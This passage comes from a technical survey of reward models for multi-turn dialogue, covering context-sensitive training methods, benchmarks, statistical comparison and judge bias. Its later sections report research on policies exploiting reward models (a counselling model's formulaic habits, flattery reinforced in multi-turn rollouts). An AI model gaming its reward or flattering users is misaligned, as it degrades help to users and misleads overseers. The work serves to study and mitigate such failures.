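where gap_i is the reward gap under prompt i and w_i is that prompt's weight. The left side falls as m rises, so a binary search finds the answer.

The weights should reflect how likely each prompt is, given the two replies. A developer who has the model that wrote the replies can compute the weights from its token probabilities. For other data, Mao and colleagues give the replies' own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. Suppose the gap is 3 under the original prompt and 1, 0.5 and 0 under three others. With equal weights, m is about 1.0. With p = 0.4 it is about 1.5, and with p = 1 it is 3, so the entire gap counts as prompt-free. They defend p = 1 as a pessimistic estimate, since a preference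 seen under only one prompt might not depend on that prompt. The paper's list of settings doesn't include p or the number of prompts.

The estimate does not enter the loss. It decides which pairs the model trains on:

1. Draw pairs from the data and estimate the prompt-free gap between chosen and rejected reply with the current reward model.
2. Train on the pairs below a threshold, and return the others to the data for a limited number of later draws.
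3. Divide the estimated gaps into two clusters and move the threshold part of the way towards the boundary between them.

This method gives each pair a weight of one or zero at a given step, with zero for pairs in which the model already favours the chosen reply under most prompts. In the sauce example, satay has a prompt-free lead of 2.5 points, so the method holds back the pair for the child who loves peanuts. It trains on the pair for the allergic child, where the same lead counts as −2.5. The method needs no new labels, but the dataset has to contain the second pair, and an estimate over K prompts takes 2K runs of the reward model instead of two.

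With 300,000 training pairs, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72 to 82 percent for an 8B Llama model and from 66 to 75 percent for a 7B Mistral model. When trained with borrowed replies, the models reached 77 and 70 percent, respectively. These are averages over three runs.

The results with length reversals were weaker. A 1B model trained normally on SHP with the reversals scored 46.4 percent on RewardBench, and selecting pairs raised this to 51.6 percent, but a model trained on the original pairs alone scored 52.0 percent. Mao and colleagues say the method favoured the original pairs because the reversals were easier to learn. They don't report accuracy on the reversals, so the method may have limited the harm from the added data without teaching the model to follow requests for a short or long reply.

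They also trained policies with DPO, and the MT-Bench score rose from 7.83 to 8.44 on the first turn and from 6.51 to 8.03 on the second. The reward model had learned from single posts, so the larger second-turn gain may not reflect better use of the conversation history. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ODIN produced a similar second-turn gain by correcting only for length.

A reward model can also have a small prompt-free gap even if it scores replies poorly. Suppose it gives credit for length only when a reply is on topic. The satay reply then leads by 2.5 points under every question about sauce, and the two replies tie under unrelated prompts. If one of 20 equally weighted prompts concerns sauce, the prompt-free gap m is only 0.09, and almost all of the credit for length counts as prompt-related. Estimating the gap over versions of the same conversation with and without the allergy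 would give the full 2.5 points.

### Contrasting two contexts for the same reply

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, keep an answer fixed and train a model to choose the context that supports it. Their models are policies that repair code or answer questions about images, not reward models. The input contains a question, an answer and two similar contexts, labelled A and B in random order. If Δ is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct letter minus its score for the other, the loss is

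loss = −log σ( clip(Δ, −c, c) )

Xu and colleagues add this to the usual GRPO objective with a small weight, 0.005 for the coding agents. The clip replaces any Δ outside [−c, c] with the nearest limit, where the gradient is zero. This keeps easy examples from dominating, but it also removes the gradient from examples that the model gets badly wrong. Clipping only at the upper limit would keep the gradient for those examples.

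Suitable contexts are hard to find. Xu and colleagues needed pairs of records that concerned the same function in the same version of a program but addressed different problems, and they found only about 1,000 such pairs in 66,000 records of coding agents at work. They also masked the edits in the records so that the model could not simply match the answer's text to one of the contexts.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, adding the context loss to GRPO raised an 8B agent's success rate from 28.0 to 30.2 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on the same context pairs before GRPO lowered the rate to 6.4 percent, and turning the pairs into reinforcement learning tasks with a reward for choosing the right letter gave 27.6 percent. Fine-tuning and the context loss both taught models to choose the right context in 85 to 93 percent of cases, so this skill alone doesn't make a model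 use context well elsewhere. The agents' records resemble conversation history because they consist of earlier steps and observations.

A reward model has no letters to choose between, but it could compare one reply's reward in two contexts. The following adaptation is an illustration, not a published method (DARM, the successor to AttnRM, has a related aim). Let x⁺ be the context that suits reply y and x⁻ the one that doesn't:

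loss₁ = −log σ( r(x⁺, y) − r(x⁻, y) )

The context-free score b(y) cancels here, but a(x) does not. The model can lower this loss by giving every reply a higher reward in x⁺, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Using two replies in both contexts solves that problem:

loss₂ = −log σ( [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂)] − [r(x₂, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)] )

Here y₁ suits x₁ and y₂ suits x₂. The table applies these losses to the invented rewards from the sauce example.

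| Comparison | Difference in reward | Loss | Parts of the reward that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satay: loves peanuts minus allergic | 2.5 | 0.08 | a and c |
| Soy and ginger: allergic minus loves peanuts | −0.5 | 0.97 | a and c |
| Both replies in both contexts | 2.0 | 0.13 | c |
| Ordinary preference loss, summed over the two contexts | 3.5 and −1.5 | 1.73 | b and c |

The first row looks almost perfect, although 1.5 of the 2.5 points come from a(x). The second row shows a large error even though the context-dependent part is correct. Loss₂ measures only the context-dependent part, so it does not reduce satay's context-free lead. It is also low while satay still ranks first for the allergic child. Only the ordinary preference loss on both versions reveals the wrong ranking. A context contrast is therefore better as an addition to preference reversals than as a replacement for them.

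The labels must show which context suits which reply, and history reversals already supply them. The replies should also avoid quoting the difference between the contexts, or the model can succeed by matching words. For example, if a satay recipe opens with "Since your son loves peanuts", the model can match it to its context without knowing that satay contains peanuts.

### Information bottlenecks

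*InfoRM* (2024), one of the methods that Zang and colleagues compared with theirs, uses an encoder to compress the context and reply into a representation S. A small network then calculates the reward from S alone. The general form of such an information bottleneck is to maximise

I(S; label) − β · I(S; input)

The first term rewards information that predicts the preference, the second penalises all the information that S retains, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs no labels beyond ordinary preference pairs.

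A bottleneck can remove irrelevant detail, but this objective doesn't favour the conversation over the reply. Suppose the longer reply wins 80 percent of the time. Knowing which reply is longer takes 1 bit and provides 0.28 bits about the label. Suppose also that a fact in the history decides 5 percent of pairs and is irrelevant to the rest. Keeping that fact takes 0.34 bits and provides 0.05 bits about the label. Length is therefore worth keeping when β is below 0.28, but the fact is worth keeping only when β is below 0.15. Between those values, the bottleneck keeps length and discards the fact. A model can thus do well on this objective by relying on a shortcut that takes few bits and is usually right.

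The compressed representation can also help detect exploitation of the reward model during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a later account of InfoRM, reports that replies which exploit the reward model lie unusually far from ordinary replies in this space. The distance is measured as Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary replies vary in each direction. However, an ordinary-looking satay recipe would not stand out.

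*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* addresses biases that simple measures miss. Many earlier methods target a single bias or measure only linear correlation. If a reward is highest for replies of medium length, its linear correlation with length can be zero even though it clearly depends on length. Mutual information detects this dependence. However, removing a bias towards one feature of the reply doesn't determine what the model uses instead, which may be another feature of the reply.

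Training on preference reversals can change this, because a bottleneck then has to keep something from the context to predict the label at all.

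## Comparing the result with a standard reward model

A reward model can beat a standard one on a public benchmark without making better use of the conversation. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, consists almost entirely of single requests with no earlier turns. Changing the learning rate or base model can also change a benchmark score by more than most methods that give more weight to the conversation.

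### RewardBench and its successor

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 preference pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better reply the higher score. A fifth section, Prior Sets, adds about 17,200 pairs from older datasets. These include 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which Lambert and colleagues describe as the only multi-turn data.

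Those conversations hardly affect the final score. The Prior Sets section has a weight of 0.5 out of 4.5, half that of any other section, and its four datasets count equally, so the multi-turn pairs contribute 2.8 percent of the score. When Li and colleagues tested their MUSIC data on RewardBench, they averaged only the four main sections, which leaves these pairs out.

Chat Hard depends heavily on the final query. In 226 of its 456 pairs, the worse reply answers a slightly different prompt, so it can read well and still be wrong. Part of Safety also depends on the final query, because 250 of its 740 pairs have harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the worse reply is a refusal. In Reasoning, 984 of the 1,431 pairs contrast working code with buggy code, and a model can often spot a bug without the prompt. The best model in the 2024 results, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall and 76.8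 on Chat Hard.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct reply and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 percent. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unused requests from real users. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. The table shows how the worse replies differ in each domain and gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, which had the highest average in the published results (84.1).

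| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the other replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different request | 98.4 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint in the prompt | 66.3 |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should decline | 96.7 |
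| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, while several others are equally good | 81.2 |

Focus and precise instruction following both test whether the model uses the final query, yet the scores are 32 points apart. The model almost never picks a reply to another question, but a third of the time it fails to pick the reply that obeys a constraint such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Recognising the topic of a message is evidently much easier than checking its details. In Safety, the correct reply always declines and the other three comply, so a reward model that always prefers refusals could do well while making little use of the prompt.

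Malik and colleagues don't report how many of their prompts contain earlier turns, and none of the six domains tests those turns separately. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses the same benchmark but drops the Ties domain, sets aside 500 cases for developing its evaluation method, and tests on the remaining 1,263. Its judges also see all four replies at once. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the ones above, even though both are reported under the same benchmark's name.

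### RMB and longer conversations

RMB, the benchmark used to test both attention methods, covers 49 real-world scenarios, according to Wu. Malik and colleagues note that its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and that a language model judges which reply is better. Accuracy on RMB therefore measures agreement with a model's preferences. A reward model trained on another model's judgments could improve on RMB by learning preferences which that model shares with RMB's judge.

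Newer benchmarks use longer dialogues. *PRMB* (2026) tests whether reward models share the preferences of counsellors in long conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It contains preference pairs and lists for best-of-N selection. The paper criticises existing benchmarks for focusing on short contexts or brief multi-turn exchanges. It also describes RoleRMBench, an earlier benchmark for role-playing dialogue, where a good reply must suit the character and the story so far.

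*InterMT* (2025) covers conversations that mix text and images. Judge models rate single turns and whole conversations on nine dimensions, and the benchmark compares their ratings with human ones. In another task, they identify what the user wanted and whether the conversation provided it. This comes closer to testing the use of history than comparing two final replies. However, it requires a model that can write an explanation, so a scalar reward model could do only the scoring and comparison tasks.

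Even in a long conversation, the history may not affect which reply is better. In a counselling dialogue, one reply may be better simply because it is warmer, whatever the client said ten turns earlier. If the final-query-only model from the earlier protocol matches the full-context model on a multi-turn benchmark, the benchmark is a weak test of how well models use the history. The same caution applies to Long-RewardBench, whose long inputs are mostly documents.

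### Setting up a fair comparison

The baseline needs as much care as the new method, because a new method with tuned settings can easily beat a baseline with poor ones. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and found that ordinary choices had a large effect on scores. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on the plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, and the best one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. With one base model and one dataset, scores ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

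Two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes can still score differently. One such pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another scored 72.9 and 71.9. These differences imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between runs, though two pairs give only a rough estimate. If the estimate holds, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1 point when comparing five runs of each method and about 2 points when comparing single runs, which is as large as AttnRM's average gain on outside preference data.

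A fair test of a context method could follow these steps:

1. Start every reward model from the same weights and use the same preference pairs and number of training steps. Give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new method, and choose all settings on data that the final test doesn't use.
2. Train each version with five random seeds and report every result.
3. Include the reply-only and final-query-only models from the earlier protocol.
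4. Add a control with the same extra loss but the wrong targets. For AttnRM, this means rewarding attention to random segments.
5. Report accuracy separately for pairs that the history decides and for all other pairs.
6. Test the surviving methods in best-of-N selection, and then in policy training.

The segments that GPT-4o marked as relevant in HH-RLHF are concentrated near the end of the conversation, so a control that used segments drawn uniformly at random from the whole context would differ in position as well as relevance. Shuffling the labels between conversations is better. If GPT-4o marked the seventh and tenth segments of one conversation, the control rewards attention to the seventh and tenth segments of another. This preserves the number and position of the segments and removes only their connection to the text. Dou and colleagues came closest to such a control with the version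 that rewards attention to the whole context, which kept part of the gain.

Splitting the results matters because, as in the deletion test, an average hides what happens on the few pairs where the better reply depends on the conversation history. If these pairs are 5 percent of the data, raising accuracy on them from 50 to 80 percent adds only 1.5 points to overall accuracy. A method that only reduces a preference for long replies could add as much.

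Both reward models judge the same pairs, so the comparison should use the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose that on 400 history pairs, only the new model is right on 60 and only the standard one on 40. The new model leads by 20 pairs, or 5 points, and the standard error is

√(60 + 40 − 20²/400) / 400 = 2.5 points

This gives a 95 percent interval from just above zero to about 10 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of pairs would give a wider interval, which at 70 percent accuracy would include zero.

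Training takes most of the compute. Dou and colleagues needed about six hours on two machines to train a reward model and six hours on four machines to train a policy. With eight graphics cards per machine, that is 96 card-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Training four versions of a reward model with five seeds each would take 1,920 card-hours, before any policy training. Scoring an 8B model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, so there is little reason to limit testing.

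### From ranking pairs to better replies

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts its best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their results when used to choose among 16 replies to each prompt from seven other tests, and found a correlation of 0.87. Those seven tests mostly covered mathematics, code, facts and following instructions, so the correlation may not hold for long conversations.

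They deliberately generated the replies with a fairly weak model. Stronger models got too many of the 16 right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The same problem arises when testing whether a reward model uses the conversation history. If 2 percent of a policy's replies overlook the peanut allergy, only 28 percent of prompts will have at least one bad reply among 16. On the other 72 percent, any reward model will choose a safe reply. A developer should keep the prompts that produce both kinds of reply, or generate more candidates with a weaker model.

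Policy training is a much less sensitive test. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B policy using PPO with each of 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before this training. The table shows five of the runs.

| Base model of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the policy | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
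| Same as the policy | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same as the policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Later version of the policy's model | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward models in the first four rows differ by as much as 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them perform almost the same. The reward model in the last row is the best of the five on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, yet the policy trained with it barely improves. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy. They found the same pattern with a different penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also gave weaker results.

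*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports an even less favourable result for the original RewardBench, on which higher scores among top reward models went with worse performance after RLHF. A developer should therefore build both the standard and the context-trained reward model from the policy's own base model, and use the same prompts to train both policies. If the two policies then perform equally well on general tests of mathematics or knowledge, the reward models may still differ in their use of conversation history, which such tests rarely require. The developer should also test the policies on conversations in which an early detail determines the answer.

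### How certain a win rate is

AttnRM's best-known result is a win rate of 64 percent against a standard reward model on harmlessness, from 36 wins, 44 ties and 20 losses. Without the ties, 56 comparisons remain. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, is suitable for samples this small. For a win rate p among n decided comparisons, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

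where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Here p is 36/56, or 0.643, and z²/n is 0.069. The centre is (0.643 + 0.034) / 1.069 = 0.634, and the distance to each limit is 0.122. The interval therefore runs from 51 to 76 percent. The AttnRM policy is probably better, but its advantage could be very small or quite large.

AttnRM won 24 helpfulness comparisons against WARM and lost 18. Its win rate, excluding ties, is 57 percent, with an interval from 42 to 71 percent, so the two could be equal on helpfulness. A developer would need about 900 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true win rate of 57 percent, assuming the same share of ties.

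A shortcut shows whether the interval excludes 50 percent. It does so if

(wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

is greater than 1.96. The AttnRM policy passes this test in four of its twelve comparisons with policies trained on other reward models. Three are against the standard reward model and one is against the standard model with a KL penalty, on summaries. None of the six comparisons with WARM and LSAM passes. Adding up the three tasks gives 100 wins and 78 losses against WARM, for a win rate of 56 percent and an interval from 49 to 63 percent. All twelve results favour AttnRM, but they share the same AttnRM policies, so they aren't twelve independent confirmations.

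The uncertainty in the interaction distillation result depends on how Zang chose the prompts. The policy averaged 37 wins and 24 losses per round on helpfulness, over five rounds of 100 samples. If the rounds used 500 different prompts, the totals are 185 wins and 120 losses, and the interval for the win rate, excluding ties, is 55 to 66 percent. If the judge saw the same 100 prompts five times, repeating them adds little information about other prompts, and the interval is closer to 48 to 72 percent.

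These intervals also leave out the variation between training runs. They describe how two particular trained policies would compare on more prompts of the same kind. Retraining the reward model and policy with new seeds could change the win rate further, and testing the same two policies on more prompts would not measure that variation.

### The published gains side by side

The table collects one or two main results for each method. An arrow leads from the baseline's accuracy to that of the new method.

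| Method | Base model | Training data | Test | Result | Labels or judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnRM, Dou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | HH-RLHF | WebGPT, SHP and RMB | 58.8 → 60.7 | Human and model labels |
| AttnRM, policy | Llama 3.1 8B | HH-RLHF | 100 harmlessness prompts | 64% win rate | GPT-4o |
| Interaction distillation, Zang | Llama 3 8B | HH-RLHF | RMB and RewardBench | 64.8 → 68.1 | Benchmark labels |
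| Interaction distillation, policy | Llama 3 8B | HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, five rounds of 100 | 66% win rate | GPT-4o |
| MUSIC, Li and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Skywork and 31,000 synthetic pairs | RewardBench | 85.7 → 87.2 | Benchmark labels |
| Borrowed replies, Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 700,000 public pairs, enlarged to 2.4 million | RewardBench | 80.6 → 84.2 | Benchmark labels |
| Reversals by criterion, Pitis and colleagues | Mistral 7B | RPR and UltraFeedback | Multifaceted Bench | 67.9 → 78.7 | Dataset labels |
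| Selection by prompt-free gap, Mao and colleagues | Llama 8B | 300,000 pairs | RewardBench | 72 → 82 | Benchmark labels |
| CARP, Lu and colleagues | Gemma 9B | Preference pairs, with 80,000 replies for the decoder | RewardBench | 83.2 → 86.8 | Benchmark labels |

The size of these gains is not a fair basis for ranking the methods. The reversals by criterion gained 11 points on a test that supplies explicit criteria, as their training data does. Selection by prompt-free gap started from a baseline of 72 percent, which left far more room for improvement than MUSIC's baseline of 85.7 percent. None of the rows measures accuracy on pairs where only the conversation history determines which response is better.

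The gain from a single method also varies between experiments. On RewardBench, borrowed replies added 3.6 points in Liu and colleagues' own test, 2.7 points in the CARP experiments with a 9B Gemma model, and 5 points in Mao and colleagues' experiments with an 8B Llama model. The largest and smallest of these gains differ by more than interaction distillation's lead over its closest rival.

The two HH-RLHF rows also have different baselines. On the harmlessness part of RMB, the standard reward model scored 66.7 percent in AttnRM's experiments and 56.6 percent in the interaction distillation experiments. Both were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. The 10-point difference could come from the Llama version, the training settings or the way the researchers ran the benchmark. It is several times larger than the gain from either method. Ranking the methods would require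 a new experiment that tests them all on one baseline.

### Stronger models and newer data

Zang and Dou et al. trained their dialogue reward models only on HH-RLHF, a dataset from 2022. Neither study tested whether the gains remain with newer preference data, and there are reasons to doubt that all of them would.

Better data can fix some of the same errors. The standard HH-RLHF model in Zang's experiments got 50 percent on Chat Hard, which is no better than guessing, and interaction distillation raised this to 55 percent. Li and colleagues' baseline, a 9B Gemma model trained on the newer Skywork data without any context method, got 84 percent. The base models also differ, so the data can't explain the whole difference. But a model that already recognises most replies to the wrong question has less to gain from an objective that teaches it to recognise them.

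CARP and MUSIC improved baselines that already scored above 80 percent on RewardBench. However, MUSIC changes the data, so its gain is not evidence that an attention term would help the same model. In the long-document experiments, by contrast, further preference training raised a weaker scalar reward model's score by one point but did not improve Skywork-Reward-V2.

Improvements in how a reward model uses conversation history might carry over better than improvements on RewardBench. Most of Skywork's pairs can be judged with little use of earlier details, such as an allergy mentioned two turns before. A model can therefore score well on Focus and still give too little weight to the conversation.

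A small experiment could settle whether AttnRM's benefit comes mostly from compensating for an older dataset. A developer would train standard and AttnRM reward models from the same instruction-tuned base, once on HH-RLHF and once on a newer mixture, and test all four on history reversals. The developer would then compare AttnRM's gain over the standard model on the two datasets. If AttnRM adds 8 points with HH-RLHF but only 1 with the newer data, most of its benefit came from compensating for the older dataset. With five seeds for each combination, the experiment requires training 20 reward models and no policies.

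### Bias in model judges

Most of the policy results above depend on a language model's verdict. Random errors by the judge pull a win rate towards 50 percent. If a policy's replies are truly better in 73 percent of decided comparisons and the judge is right 80 percent of the time, the measured win rate is

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 64 percent

Such errors make a method look less effective than it is. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can favour one policy, and adding prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain.

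Position is the easiest bias to control. Dou and colleagues randomized the order of the replies, which prevents a preference for the first reply from consistently helping either policy, though the preference still adds noise. Li and colleagues had every pair judged in both orders. With this method, a developer can also count contradictory verdicts as ties and report how many there were.

Judges may also prefer text that resembles their own. Researchers had already documented this in language models, and Malik and colleagues found a milder form in reward models. They collected replies to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how reward models with different base models ranked them. Reward models gave slightly higher ranks to replies from their own base model or its family than other reward models did. The effect remained among reward models trained on the same data. The result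 of comparing a Llama reward model with a Qwen one can therefore depend partly on which model wrote the replies.

Results also depend on how a language model is asked to judge. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate each of four replies separately from 1 to 10, the models often gave several replies the same rating. The researchers also asked the models to pick the best of the four, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. This is a reasonable way to estimate how well a model can judge, but it gives language models two attempts and a scalar reward model only one.

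The most serious risk in testing the use of history is that the judge may also overlook earlier parts of the conversation. GPT-4o might read a polished satay recipe after a long conversation and miss the allergy. A policy that remembered the allergy would then get no credit for it, and could lose for giving a plainer reply. Strong models do make such errors. GPT-4 Turbo, scoring replies one at a time, agreed with only 75 percent of RPR's scenario labels, even though the deciding scenario was part of a single prompt.

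The judge should therefore be tested on the history reversals before it evaluates any policy. As in the earlier protocol, it has to get both versions of each item right, but here it must do so with the replies in both orders. If it often fails, the developer can show it the deciding fact next to the replies, or ask a narrow question such as whether the recipe contains peanuts. People should also judge a random sample of the final comparisons without knowing which policy wrote which reply. The sample should include ties, since a judge that misses the allergy may rate a safe recipe and a dangerous one equally good.

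## Using the reward model in training and finding where it fails

Best-of-N selection can only choose among replies that the policy already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to produce whatever scores well, including text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If the reward model slightly overrates a pattern, that pattern can therefore spread to most replies, even if the error hardly affects accuracy on preference pairs.

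### A reward for each turn or for the whole conversation

In a multi-turn system, the reward model can score each reply or score the finished conversation once. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) that preferences between single replies make a policy short-sighted. Asking the user for more details can look worse than answering directly, but it may lead to a better answer later. A rater who compares only the two replies can't see how the user would respond.

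Suppose a parent asks for a quick dinner and hasn't mentioned any allergy. In this example, with invented scores, a recipe scores 2 at that turn and a question about allergies scores 0.5, so turn-level training favours the recipe. But suppose three in ten of these families have an allergy that rules the recipe out. If their conversations end with a score of −3 and the others end with 2, the recipe leads to an average final score of 0.5. If the question leads to an average of 1.8, training on the finished conversation favours the question.

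A final score arrives too late to guide each reply directly. Shani and colleagues therefore train a critic to help estimate the value of reply y after conversation x:

Q(x, y) = expected [ r(finished conversation) − α · (KL penalties from this turn on) ]

MTPO replaces the reward r with the probability that a preference model favours the finished conversation over another conversation generated by the same policy.

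They tested both methods on dialogues in which a teacher model must explain a topic to a student model without knowing how the student likes to learn. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, labelled the preferences and judged the results. The turn-level baseline learned from comparisons of two replies at the same point in a dialogue, which Gemini was told to judge by their effect on the whole conversation. The table gives the average preference for the conversation-level policies over that baseline. MTPO-τ is a variant that mixes the policy with its starting model.

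| Conversation-level method | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ | 72.3% | 95.1% |

(The paper prints the reverse of the last comparison as 6.9 percent, so the correct figure may be 93.1.)

Another baseline continued the conversation from each of the two replies and compared the endings. Conversation-level RLHF still beat it, winning 59 percent of comparisons under a smaller judge. But the same judge preferred turn-level RLHF to the supervised starting policy 84 percent of the time and conversation-level RLHF only 79 percent of the time, so the ranking depends partly on which policy the methods are compared against. Language models also simulated the student and labelled the data, so it is unclear whether human learners would agree.

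One score for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply earned it, so later work has tried to assign credit to individual turns. *UserRL* (2025) includes a scheme that adds discounted later rewards to each turn's own reward. If the allergy question earns 0.5 and the safe recipe after it earns 3, a discount of 0.9 gives the question 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), which trains simulated users, normalizes each turn's reward using the mean and standard deviation of the dialogue averages in its group. The turn-level advantages in a dialogue then average to the dialogue's advantage, but a useful question with a low immediate reward still gets less credit than the answer it made possible.

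In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found that naively designed turn-level rewards lowered a customer-service agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points. To address this, they set each reward according to how well it distinguishes between actual training conversations.

Scoring each turn and adding the rewards from later turns is a reasonable start for a reward model trained on pairs of single replies, because each input then resembles its training data. Li and colleagues' MUSIC model, which guided simulated conversations better than its baseline, also selected replies one turn at a time. A developer should still check whether people judging whole conversations prefer the ones with the highest totals.

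### Histories written by the policy

When a policy trains on single replies, the conversation history comes from a dataset, but in multi-turn training the policy writes more of it with each turn. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the state at each turn as the full history, including the agent's earlier messages, so an odd habit in the first reply becomes part of the context for the second.

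The context-only part of the reward, a(x), cancels when GRPO compares several replies to the same conversation, but not after the first turn of a multi-turn rollout (one conversation generated for training), because by then the rollouts have different histories. Suppose two rollouts start from the same opening and contain two replies each, and every reply earns 1 point from b and c. In one rollout, the first reply flatters the user, who answers with thanks, and the reward model gives 1 extra point to any reply in a grateful conversation. That rollout averages 1.5 points per reply and the other averages 1, so training reinforces the flattery even though neither rollout has better replies.

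Some of that extra point may reflect a conversation that is going well, but ordinary preference labels don't determine a(x). A developer could generate a few fresh replies to each later history and subtract their average score, which would take more compute. This would also remove credit for improving the conversation, so a separate judgment of the finished conversation should supply that credit. The problem follows from the arithmetic, but its size in a real training run is unknown.

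### Exploited habits in a counselling model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) follows a policy as it learned to exploit a reward model. The policy, a 35B Qwen model, wrote the next counsellor reply in multi-turn conversations with patients. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored the replies. Training ran for 200 steps, with 16 replies to each of 32 conversations.

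Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training:

reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that the reply triggers)

Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above their group's average. It describes each habit as a rule, and a smaller model checks every new reply against the rules. A rule stays active until no sampled reply triggers it.

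Baldo and colleagues measured quality on MindEval, which rates ten-turn counselling conversations with a simulated patient on a scale from 1 to 6. The late scores are averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Training reward | Best MindEval score | Late MindEval score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while the quality of the conversations fell. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 percent. Other habits included asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options, and restating the patient's words at length before asking anything. By the end, over 90 percent of replies showed at least one of the listed habits, and the average was more than four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two.

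The largest decline was on the MindEval criterion for natural, unformulaic language, which closely matches what many of the penalties target. But the policy trained with penalties also scored higher on the other four criteria, and two other judge models also gave it a higher overall score. The experiment has one run per condition and uses simulated patients, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

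The penalties work only while the replies in a group differ. If all 16 replies open with "Okay", each loses 0.5 points and the group average falls by the same amount, so the penalty has no effect on the update. If just one reply opens differently, it gains 0.47 points relative to the average. A developer therefore needs to find a habit before it appears in every reply.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether multi-turn training would solve the problem without penalties. The policy wrote up to four replies per rollout, a language model played the patient, and the reward was the average of the reward model's scores. A reward model that used the history well could have given lower scores to repeated habits. MindEval scores still rose and then fell as before, and the policy again stacked questions and offered options. These results show that access to the policy's own history didn't prevent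 exploitation. They also suggest that the reward model gave the repetition too little weight, but Baldo and colleagues didn't test this by scoring the same reply with and without earlier repetitions.

Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. The new training set added about 15,000 pairs, which contrasted penalised replies with high-scoring clean ones, to the original 30,000 or so. Accuracy on test pairs barely moved, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, and the policy exploited the new model as well. Most of its new habits were different. For example, it had padded its replies before, but now it closed conversations with replies as short as "Night." Long restatements and stacked questions also came back. A developer who retrains a reward model to use context should expect new exploits and read samples of the policy's replies throughout training.

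### Spreading the reward over tokens by attention

Attention-based credit, the method of Chan and colleagues, gives each token of a reply part of the reward, according to the last token's attention in the reward model:

reward for token t = β · w_t · r + (1 − β) · r (if t is the last token)

Here w_t is the token's share of the attention on the reply, and r is the reward model's score. The shares add up to 1, so the token rewards add up to r whatever the attention pattern. Changing the pattern therefore changes how quickly and reliably the policy learns to write the complete reply with the highest reward, but not which reply that is.

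Chan and colleagues compared average rewards during PPO training for the method, for spreading the reward evenly over all tokens, and for the usual single reward at the end.

| Task | By attention | Even spread | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

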